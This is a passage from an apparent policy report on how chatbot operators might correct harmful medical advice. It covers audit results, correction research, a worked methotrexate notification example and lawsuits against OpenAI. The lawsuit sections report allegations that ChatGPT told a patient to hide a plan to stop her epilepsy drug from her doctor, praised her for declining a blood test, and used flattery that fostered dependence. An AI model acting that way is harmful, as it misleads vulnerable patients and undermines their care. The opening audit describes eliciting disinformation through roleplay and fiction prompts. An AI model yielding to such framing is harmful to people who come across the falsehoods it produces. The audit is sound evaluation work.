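Prevention can work well against clear falsehoods. For *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), Modi, Alex and colleagues asked six chatbots in November 2025 to write health disinformation. They used 90 prompts on six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer. Thirty prompts asked directly, 30 had the chatbot play a character and 30 asked for fiction. The table shows how many prompts of each type produced a false claim presented as fact, without a correction or disclaimer.

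| Chatbot | Direct request | Playing a character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 28 | 24 |

ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, so a chatbot can resist such requests even when they are disguised. Gemini's results show that narrow tests can miss failures, because an auditor who used only direct requests would have given it a perfect score.

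Copilot refused every direct request in a 2023 version of the test but complied with almost half in 2025. In the later test, Copilot ran on GPT-5 and ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.1, two closely related OpenAI models. The gap between the two chatbots may therefore be due more to the safeguards around the models than to the models themselves, although the audit can't separate the two effects.

Platforms already ban claims like these, and the users in the audit deliberately asked for falsehoods. A parent with a constipated baby wants the truth and doesn't mention any well-known myth. We therefore can't infer from ChatGPT's and Claude's perfect scores whether either chatbot would ask the baby's age.

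### How many clean answers are enough?

When YouTube removes a video, anyone can open the link and confirm that it is gone. A chatbot's operator can't confirm with one check that an error is gone, because the model draws its words at random. It might give good advice about the baby 50 times and recommend water the 51st time. This is the main technical objection to treating correcting a chatbot as a kind of takedown.

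Repeated testing can't prove that the error rate is zero, but it can put an upper limit on it. Suppose the chatbot still recommends water in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate above 1% would therefore produce at least one failure in 300 conversations more than 95% of the time, so an operator that finds none can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

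A limit of 1% may not be low enough. If 100,000 parents ask about a constipated baby, the chatbot could still give up to 1,000 of them the dangerous advice. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the operator needs to grade 30,000 conversations and find no failures. Software can do the grading, but if it misses half of the failures, the true limit is twice as high.

The rule also holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of what parents ask. Running one wording 300 times tests only that wording, and a different approach can change the outcome a lot, as Gemini's results in the audit show. ChatGPT and Claude each had 90 clean results, which would put the upper limit at about 3.3% if the prompts were a random sample of requests for disinformation. But they were a fixed set on six topics, so the real limit could be higher.

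An operator can improve the sample by using its own logs, with names removed, so that the tests include the misspellings, missing details and half-finished questions of real parents. Even then, the result holds only for the version tested. If the model had five major updates in a year, as GPT-4o did, the operator would have to run and grade all 30,000 conversations five times.

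## Can people who received wrong advice be told?

When an operator corrects its chatbot's advice about babies and water, it protects parents who ask later, but a parent who has already asked still has the old answer and may be acting on it. Similarly, a patient who watched the garlic film and put off chemotherapy is not told when YouTube removes it. Both need a correction notice, a message saying that information they received earlier was wrong. Facebook tried something similar during the pandemic.

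### What Facebook sent

In April 2020 Facebook announced that it would show messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 claims that it later removed. According to Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020), the company didn't normally tell people that they had engaged with debunked posts, except in the case of Russian disinformation.

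Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) explains that Facebook's messages appeared in the News Feed and linked to the World Health Organization's list of debunked myths. The messages didn't identify the false post or even mention that the reader had interacted with one. According to TechNadu's *Facebook to Fight Coronavirus Misinformation With Direct Notifications*, people didn't understand why the messages were in their feeds.

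In December 2020, after the news site STAT had reported experts' criticism, Facebook redesigned its messages to people who had interacted with Covid-19 misinformation, according to KFF Health News' *Twitter, Facebook Try To Tackle Vaccine Misinformation*. The new notification said that a post the person had liked was removed because it had "false, potentially harmful information about Covid-19", Business Standard reported. Anyone who clicked saw a thumbnail of the post, how they had interacted with it and why Facebook had removed it.

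Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote that people would also see why the post was false. Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation* reports that the notices still didn't debunk anything. Both descriptions may be fair, because Rosen's example of an explanation, that a post "included the false claim that COVID-19 doesn't exist", identifies the false claim but gives no reason to disbelieve it.

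Most people who saw a false post probably never got a notice, because Facebook didn't notify people who read a post without reacting to it. The campaign group Avaaz examined 100 false posts about COVID-19 that had 117 million views and 1.7 million shares, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook to alert users exposed to coronavirus misinformation*. That is one share for every 69 views. Likes and comments would add to the number of people Facebook could notify, but probably not enough to reach most viewers.

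Rosen gave no figures on whether the notices changed what anyone believed. He reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning label on a post didn't view the post. But a label appears before someone reads the post, so we can infer little from its success about a message that arrives weeks afterward.

### How well corrections work

Psychologists have tested corrections much more thoroughly than Facebook did, and found that they work only partly. People continue to use information in their memory and reasoning after it has been explicitly retracted, which is called the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and some then read that there were no such liquids. When later asked what could have caused the explosions,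 those who read the retraction still tend to mention the liquids more than people who were never told about them.

Researchers usually express the size of a correction's effect as

*d* = (average belief without the correction − average belief with it) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If people rate a claim from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a *d* of 0.4 means that the correction lowers belief by 0.8 points.

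Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of about 75 studies found that correcting scientific misinformation had an overall effect of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. This seemed to show that corrections hardly work, but Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the figure combined two different effects.

Suppose a woman rates her belief that she should take a drug daily at 2 out of 10. A chatbot's wrong answer raises it to 8, and a correction lowers it to 5, which is a 3-point improvement but still 3 points above where she started. The meta-analysis counted the improvement as positive and the remaining error as negative, so +3 and −3 would average to zero even though the correction undid half the damage.

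Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two effects in the same data and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48, while the misinformation had a remaining effect of 0.39. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their method, partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. But they agree that corrections have an effect, which they estimate at 0.39, with a range of 0.28 to 0.50. The pooled effect of correcting health misinformation on social media is almost identical, at about 0.40.

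These averages are rough, and Simmons warns against quoting any of them because the studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, both sides of the dispute now accept that a correction typically removes some but not all of a false belief.

The benefit of a correction also fades. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports that, setting aside other factors, a correction accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people relied on false information among those tested immediately, but only 7% among those tested after a delay. In two experiments with nearly 7,000 people, Chae, Groeling and Song found that most of a correction's effect had gone within two weeks, though reminders to think about accuracy made the effect last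 longer (*Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, 2026).

How long a correction needs to be remembered depends on the mistake. A patient who is notified about a wrong drug dose only has to remember the notice until they have called a pharmacist, who can correct the prescription label or the pill box. A mother who was wrongly told that a vaccine is dangerous may not have to decide until her baby's next appointment in two months, so she would probably need a reminder shortly before it.

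### What a notice should contain

A notice should state the error and give the right information. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared four kinds of correction with no correction and measured how often people still referred to the false information afterward.

| Correction | Reduction in score |
|---|---|
| Refers directly to the error and gives an alternative | 2.53 |
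| Refers directly to the error, no alternative | 1.92 |
| Refers vaguely to the error but gives an alternative | 2.51 |
| Refers vaguely to the error, no alternative | None |

Facebook's April 2020 message is similar to the case in the last row, because it didn't identify any post and people had to find the facts on another website.

An alternative explanation helps, according to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, because people want a complete explanation and will keep a wrong one rather than have none. If a man took a supplement because a chatbot said his tiredness came from low iron, telling him "that was wrong" leaves him with no explanation for his tiredness. He is more likely to drop the idea if the notice suggests another possible cause and a test to check for it.

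Researchers used to worry that repeating a false claim to correct it would make the claim more familiar and so more believable. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes that studies have failed to replicate this effect, and finds that reminding people of the false claim helped them remember the correction. An operator can therefore quote its chatbot's wrong answer back to the user when correcting it.

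Other details of a correction seem to matter less. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, found that the layout of a correction makes little difference, and explaining where an error came from didn't help in experiments like the warehouse-fire one. A correction sent to patients therefore doesn't need to explain how the chatbot's training data led to the error.

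For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a misleading article written by AI. A general disclaimer that AI can mislead had no effect on readers' reasoning, but a specific rebuttal of the article did. Only a rebuttal combined with an earlier message designed to lower trust in AI removed the article's influence completely.

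Wrong advice from a conversation may be harder to correct than wrong advice from an article. *Debunking*, an older meta-analysis, found that misinformation persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it. Someone who has spent ten minutes asking a chatbot follow-up questions about a diet and working out how it fits their symptoms has had plenty of opportunity to come up with such reasons.

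### Should the chatbot deliver the correction?

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested who should deliver the correction. They recruited 120 people to chat with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that made false health claims, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the conversation, people got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

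All three corrections worked about equally well, lowering belief by 2.6 to 3 points on a seven-point scale. But people whose correction came from Drew rated it 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups. The main comparisons included only 102 people, and the correction came minutes after a fairly harmless mistake, before anyone had acted on the advice.

Sen and Lee see the higher trust as a reason to let chatbots correct themselves, but that trust is good for users only if the chatbot deserves it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A correction notice is one of the few pieces of feedback a user might get. If it mainly reassures them, they may believe the next wrong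 dose just as readily. An operator could deliver the notice in the original chat, where the user will recognize it, and tell the user to confirm the right dose with a pharmacist.

### What an operator knows, and whom it can't reach

A chatbot's operator often has what it needs to notify someone who received wrong advice, because it keeps the exact question, the answer and an account to contact. YouTube also keeps a watch history for many signed-in viewers, so it could message people who watched a film claiming that garlic cures cancer. But it can't tell whether they believed the film or have cancer. A chatbot's records may include the user's diagnosis, her medication and what she planned to do next, if she typed them.

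ChatGPT already has a channel that could carry corrections to some users. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says that people who connect their medical records can get "proactive updates", for example when a new record arrives or the software detects a trend in their health data. The page doesn't mention using these updates to correct earlier answers. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of November 19, 2026 lets the company use this health information to communicate with users and protect their safety, which seems broad enough to cover a warning about a dangerous dose.

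Many people would still be out of reach. The operator can't look up a chat that it has deleted, and it may have no contact details for someone who used the chatbot without an account. If the answer came through another company's app, that company may be the only one that knows who the user is. Searching only dedicated health features would also miss many health conversations. OpenAI reported that when it tested a separate health space, more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place outside it.

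Privacy is a problem even when the operator can find the person. Software, and probably some staff, must read conversations about pregnancy, HIV or depression to identify who got bad advice. The notice can also expose the user. If a husband sees "our earlier advice about ending a pregnancy was wrong" on his wife's locked phone, he learns that she asked about it, which she may not have told him. The alert on the screen should say only that there is important information about an earlier answer.

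Also, the account holder may not be the patient. A daughter who asked about her father's tablets would have to pass the warning on to him, so the notice should include a request to do so.

### A wrong dose, step by step

People with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot has been telling arthritis patients to take it daily. All the numbers below are invented except one response rate from Facebook.

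The operator first confirms the fault by asking the chatbot similar questions, fixes the fault so that nobody else gets the advice, and works out when it began. It then searches its logs from that period for the drug's name, including brand names and misspellings, and finds 200,000 conversations that mention the drug. The chatbot gave the dangerous advice in 2,000 of them.

The operator doesn't know which 2,000, so a classifier reads them all. It catches 95% of the bad answers, or 1,900, but also flags 2% of the 198,000 sound ones, or 3,960. If the operator contacted everyone flagged, it would write to 5,860 people, and two-thirds of them would have received sound advice. In general,

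people contacted needlessly = *f* × (*N* − *B*)

where *N* is the number of conversations searched, *B* is the number with bad advice and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of sound answers that the software flags by mistake.

Before sending anything, the operator ranks the flagged conversations by danger. A user who wrote that she started the tablets on Monday and now has mouth sores, a sign of poisoning, goes to the top, and a student who wanted help with a pharmacology essay goes to the bottom. If someone has connected their medical records and given permission to use them, the operator can check their medication list to see whether they take the drug.

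Clinicians then read the conversations in that order. The review needs clinicians because a schedule that is wrong for arthritis may be right for certain cancers. At two minutes each, 5,860 conversations take 195 hours, so 25 clinicians could finish in a working day. Suppose they confirm 98% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Got dangerous advice | Got sound advice |
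|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the logs | 2,000 | 198,000 |
| Flagged by software | 1,900 | 3,960 |
| Confirmed by clinicians and contacted | 1,862 | 198 |
| Respond, at Facebook's rate for COVID-19 information | 326 | 35 |

The clinicians cut the number of needless messages from 3,960 to 198. The tradeoff is that the search missed 138 people who got the dangerous advice, in addition to anyone whose chat was never in the logs.

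The message could read:

> On March 5, ChatGPT wrongly told you to take methotrexate every day. People with arthritis take it once a week, and daily doses can be fatal. If you have taken it more than once in the past week, call a poison center or go to an emergency department now, even if you feel well. Otherwise, check your schedule with your pharmacist before the next dose.

The response rate in the table is a pessimistic guess. In April 2020 Rosen reported that Facebook had directed more than 2 billion people to information about COVID-19 and that over 350 million of them, or about 17.5%, had clicked through. A personal warning about a drug someone is taking should get a much higher response rate. But even if 60% responded, about 745 people who had received potentially fatal advice would not have. The operator should therefore record who has opened and acknowledged the notice, and try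 the others again by email or telephone within hours.

The provider also has to correct the records in the user's account. The old answer stays in the chat history, where she may reread it before her next dose. ChatGPT can also save memories from conversations and use them later, and users can ask it to update the medication list in their Health profile. If "methotrexate, daily" was saved in either place, even a corrected model may use it and repeat the mistake.

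### Why not check every answer this way?

An operator could run a classifier over all its health answers instead of waiting for a pharmacist to complain, but false alarms would be a much bigger problem. If 30,000 of 300 million health answers a week were dangerous, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 3 million sound ones, or 100 for every dangerous one. Clinicians could hardly read that many conversations a week, and the rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half the warnings to be right. Notices are therefore practical mainly for a known fault on a narrow subject.

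The harm from a needless notice depends on its wording. An arthritis patient who already takes methotrexate weekly is not harmed by reading that weekly is correct. If the notice said only that "some of our advice about your medication may have been inaccurate", she might stop taking a drug she needs. People who get several such notices may also start to ignore them, including any that do apply to them.

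### How medicine contacts patients

Doctors and health agencies already accept some false alarms. In 2008 officials in Las Vegas wrote to tens of thousands of former patients of an endoscopy clinic where staff had reused syringes, urging them to get tested for hepatitis and HIV. Only a small fraction had caught an infection there, but nobody could tell which ones without a blood test.

Medical recalls also depend on records kept in advance. In the United States, makers of certain implants, including some heart devices, must be able to trace each one to a patient. Tablets are harder to trace because a pharmacy knows who collected a drug but may not know which batch they got. It may therefore have to contact everyone who could have received the faulty batch. A chatbot operator with intact logs is more like the implant maker, since it can find the individual answer.

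Perhaps the closest comparison is a laboratory that finds a mistake in a result it has reported. American laboratories must promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep a copy of the original. The notice usually goes to a doctor, who knows whether the patient has started treatment because of the wrong result and can decide what to do.

Most chatbot users have no doctor in that position. A woman who reads that she has taken too much methotrexate has to judge for herself how serious it is, perhaps late at night and using the same app that gave her the wrong dose. Doctors can treat methotrexate poisoning with folinic acid, an antidote that works best when given early. An operator that sends such a notice should include a phone number that reaches a clinician at any hour, because stating the correct dose isn't enough to help someone who has already taken the wrong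 one.

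## What does the law require after a chatbot gives harmful advice?

If a chatbot has told arthritis patients to take methotrexate every day, its operator has an obvious moral reason to warn them, but its legal duties are much less clear. The laws behind video takedowns cover what platforms do about other people's posts. Medical device law requires companies to report and correct dangerous faults, but it mostly doesn't cover general chatbots. In 2026, several injured users and bereaved families sued OpenAI in California, partly over which rules apply where these laws don't.

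### Laws written for other people's posts

In the United States, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a patient gives up chemotherapy after watching the garlic film, she can sue the man who made it, but a claim against YouTube for hosting it would almost certainly fail. Section 230 also protects a platform that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, so the man would have little hope of winning a suit against YouTube for taking the film down.

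The First Amendment gives platforms a further defense. As Douek explains, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the amendment largely protects their choices about what to host. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was a party to several lawsuits over restrictions on vaccine posts, and none succeeded. American law therefore lets YouTube remove false health claims but doesn't require it to.

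Section 230 is a poor fit for chatbots because it protects a company only from liability for someone else's information. Congress defined a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. When ChatGPT writes a dosing schedule, OpenAI's software generates every word. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law would not protect text composed by AI, though the Court decided that case without ruling on Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

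The argument for protection from liability is that a model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt, much as a search engine displays excerpts from websites. This argument is most persuasive when a chatbot quotes a page word for word. But courts often ask whether a company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Google's withdrawn liver Overviews took their numbers from other sites, but the fault was that Gemini left out the context, and Google would find it hard to blame those sites for the omission.

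In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss the suit, possibly because its lawyers doubted the argument would work. Section 230 also protects companies from suits over content they remove, but a chatbot operator has little use for that protection because the replies it filters come from its own model, which can't sue.

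The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more of platforms. A hosting service must provide a way to report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it learns of such content and doesn't act promptly. If it removes a post, it must give the uploader its reasons, even when the post was legal but broke the platform's own rules, as is often the case with health misinformation. On a large platform such as YouTube, the uploader then has six months to complain to the company and can also go to an independent dispute body.

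These procedures also assume that a third party posted the content. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provided, at that user's request. When a woman asks ChatGPT about garlic, OpenAI provides the answer. If OpenAI later filters that answer, no uploader exists to receive the reasons or file an appeal. The procedures do fit the pages that users create when they share their chats by link.

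Under another part of the Act, which depends less on posts, the European Commission can designate search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to public health. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. A designated service would have to look for patterns of dangerous answers, but this duty wouldn't entitle individual users to a correction.

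### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. His account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in San Francisco. The court has not yet tested that account.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it advised him to see a healthcare provider. He says such advice became rarer as his conversations grew longer and more personal. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It also gave him a recovery plan.

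In the summer of 2025, Winters reported dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner and not to consider his condition serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. On July 13, hours after it reassured him about tenderness in his groin, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His doctors said his immobility had probably helped cause it.

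Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- end conversations automatically when a user needs immediate medical help
- refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, in a way users can't get around
- destroy GPT-4o, the model he used, or stop offering it for any purpose
- delete training data built from consumers' use of GPT-4o
- warn users that it can give dangerous medical advice and make them psychologically dependent
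- disclose the sources of its training data and keep records that outsiders can audit
- pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe

The audit is the most useful of these. Destroying GPT-4o would now protect few ChatGPT users, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Refusing to discuss treatment at all could do harm, since Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing was often more dangerous than following a model's advice. If the software closed the conversation in an emergency, it would first have to tell the user to call an ambulance.

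Winters doesn't ask OpenAI to find and warn other people who received similar advice. If a court defined "training data" broadly, the deletion order might even destroy records that would identify them. A lawsuit by one person tends to focus on his injury and on future users, so people who received harmful advice but haven't sued are easy to overlook.

OpenAI responded that its chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that blaming chatbots alone for what happens in patients' care was misguided and could keep people from useful tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* points out that OpenAI also invites users to upload their health records.

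Winters's suit followed one in which a Texas couple made a similar argument that May, after their son's fatal overdose. The same article nonetheless repeats a description of Winters's suit as the first known case to argue that a general chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the couple allege ChatGPT's dosing recommendations amounted to practicing medicine without a license, and that they too want OpenAI to pause its health products.

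David Rosenthal, of Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a former Amazon software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death at 31. Wan took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. Before job interviews, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents allege that GPT-4o planned for her to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on January 16. They also allege that it advised her not to tell her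 doctor and praised her for declining a blood test to measure the drug level.

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange in which Wan asked about cutting pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT allegedly agreed enthusiastically and called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard.

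Wan died on or about February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her lamotrigine level was 0.64 micrograms per milliliter, far below the laboratory's range of 3 to 14, which is good evidence that she had taken little of the drug recently. It doesn't prove that stopping the drug killed her, because people with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medication, and she had been having near-daily seizures for years.

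A rule about how fast to reduce lamotrigine might not have caught the alleged advice, because the US label generally calls for reducing the drug in stages over at least two weeks, and Wan's plan took longer. The greater danger was that she stopped the drug without her doctor's knowledge. If her parents' account is accurate, ChatGPT omitted a warning to consult the doctor and also told her to hide the plan.

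Pusateri called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. OpenAI gave a similar reply to the overdose suit. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after Wan's estimated date of death. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*, the company retired the model because few people were still using it.

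By the summer of 2026, courts had not decided whether a chatbot that gives harmful advice is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that people misuse, according to The Next Web. The claims in the Wan case were still undecided when EconoTimes reported on it in late October. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the legal theories in an earlier ChatGPT lawsuit untested. On February 3, 2026, a California court joined several similar cases in one coordinated proceeding, according to Tech Justice Law. Coordination could produce consistent rulings on questions the cases share.

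### Public opinion or a doctor's advice?

OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech and that the First Amendment limits what courts can do about them. A widow is already contesting such a defense in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. OpenAI would have a harder time making that argument about Wan, who allegedly told ChatGPT the drug and the dose.

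Douek explains that under American law, falsity alone doesn't justify suppressing a statement in public debate, even on health. The law also requires a clear connection to a specific, concrete harm, or a relationship in which one person is vulnerable to another, such as that between doctor and patient. A doctor can tell a television audience that most people take too many pills, but if he carelessly tells a patient to stop taking her lamotrigine, she can sue him for malpractice.

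In a 1991 case, the protection extended to the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two people who relied on the book when picking and eating wild mushrooms became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts. The judges worried that liability would discourage people from publishing.

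An operator can compare its chatbot to that encyclopedia. The operator has no medical license, has never agreed to take on a patient, and tells users that the chatbot can make mistakes. In 2025 a Georgia court relied on OpenAI's disclaimers, among other reasons, when it rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. People also have an interest in receiving medical information, especially if they can't afford a doctor, and an operator that faced malpractice suits might refuse to provide any.

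Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot can reply to someone who describes a groin pain. In a 1985 Supreme Court case about investment newsletters, Justice Byron White described a professional as someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of the client's needs. Newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice didn't meet that description. ChatGPT allegedly reviewed Winters's test results, diagnosed him, remembered his history and told him when to worry. A person who did this for a stranger would struggle to claim that he was only taking part in public debate.

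The comparison with a doctor is therefore stronger for personal advice than for general answers. A schedule for one woman to stop taking lamotrigine resembles a consultation, while a reply to "what is lamotrigine?" resembles an encyclopedia entry, even on a private screen. Whether the advice is tailored to the person's needs and whether she relies on it matter more than whether it is private, since a letter from a friend is also private but isn't professional advice for that reason alone.

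The Supreme Court has made it harder for states to regulate professional advice. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, although it accepted that patients can sue for malpractice. In 2026, it sided with a Colorado counselor who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors as applied to her talk therapy. A state that tried to ban particular medical opinions from chatbots could face a similar challenge. A negligence suit by an injured patient is less vulnerable to such a challenge because it seeks damages for careless advice that caused harm, whatever opinion the advice expressed.

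Negligence law also suits the mistakes chatbots make because, unlike a list of banned claims, it covers omissions and contextual errors. A jury in a malpractice case asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, so it can find fault with a missing question or warning even if every sentence was true. But it is hard to decide what standard to apply to an operator that isn't a doctor and whose chatbot can't examine anyone.

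### Treating the chatbot as a product

Winters's lawyers also rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. They argue that ChatGPT's flattery, memory and humanlike manner made him depend on it. They also say OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations automatically, because it already did so for requests that infringed copyright. But a request to copy a song is much easier to recognize than a pulmonary embolism that begins with a sore groin, which weakens the comparison.

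*Garcia* gave this approach some support in May 2025. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She let product claims about defects in the app proceed, but not those about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Winters's emphasis on the chatbot's memory and flattery fits her distinction, but those features are hard to separate from the words that kept him in his recliner.

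If courts do treat chatbots as products, American law already has a basis for correction notices. Many states recognize some duty to warn customers about a danger discovered after a sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, imposes that duty when a reasonable seller would give a warning. It lists four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
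2. The seller can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it.
3. A warning can reach them and they can act on it.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The methotrexate error would meet all four conditions for users with accounts and intact logs. It might not meet the second for someone who used the chatbot without an account. An operator with better records would have less excuse for failing to warn users. This is only an argument by analogy, though, and courts would first have to accept that the answer, or the system that generated it, is a product.

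The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system put on the market after December 9, 2026 can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so companies may still dispute whether a bad answer is a defect in the software or just wrong information.

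In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to apply grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. Unlike a printed column, a chatbot asks users for their symptoms and works out a reply, but a court would have to decide whether that makes a difference.

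### When software is a medical device

Medical device law is the clearest about what a company must do after a dangerous error. Suppose a company sells an app that calculates methotrexate doses for arthritis patients, and the app tells some of them to take the drug daily. In the United States, the app is a medical device because the company intends it for treating disease.

When the company learns that the app may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it normally has 30 days to report this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The deadline is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. If it fixes the app to reduce a risk to health, it must usually report the fix within ten working days. The FDA can also order the company to notify doctors and patients.

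The rules distinguish a removal from a correction, which leaves the device in place and can be a repair, a new label or monitoring of the patient. Correction suits a chatbot much better than takedown does. The company could change the dosing formula and check on the people who had used it without withdrawing the app.

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its maker's intended use, which regulators judge from its labels, advertising and other evidence. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a general tool that supports medical care without replacing it. Inviting people to connect their medication lists arguably shows that a company expects questions about their treatment, but a company can expect a use without promoting its product for it.

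In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Neither document has a separate category for general chatbots, so an operator has to work out whether an existing exemption applies. The clinical decision exemption covers certain software for health professionals, who must be able to check the basis of each recommendation themselves. It doesn't cover advice to patients. The wellness exemption covers help with matters such as sleep and exercise, but not diagnosis or treatment. Neither exemption would cover ChatGPT's alleged plan for Wan.

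OpenAI's best argument is therefore that a general chatbot isn't a device. The FDA has shown little wish to dispute this. When the agency released the guidance, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that companies could offer, without FDA regulation, software that simply provides information. An operator that advertised its chatbot as a way to diagnose disease or set drug doses would have a much weaker argument.

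As a result, the same wrong dose can create very different legal duties, even though the risk to the patient is the same. The company behind the methotrexate app may have to report the error, correct it and warn users, while the operator of a general chatbot has no comparable duty to tell the FDA.

The EU also looks at the maker's intended purpose, and general software doesn't become a device just because people use it for health. The maker of a device must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone died. If it corrects a device to reduce such a risk, it must send users a field safety notice describing the problem and what they should do. This is very close to a correction notice, but it normally goes to everyone with the affected product, not only those who received the wrong dose.

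### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

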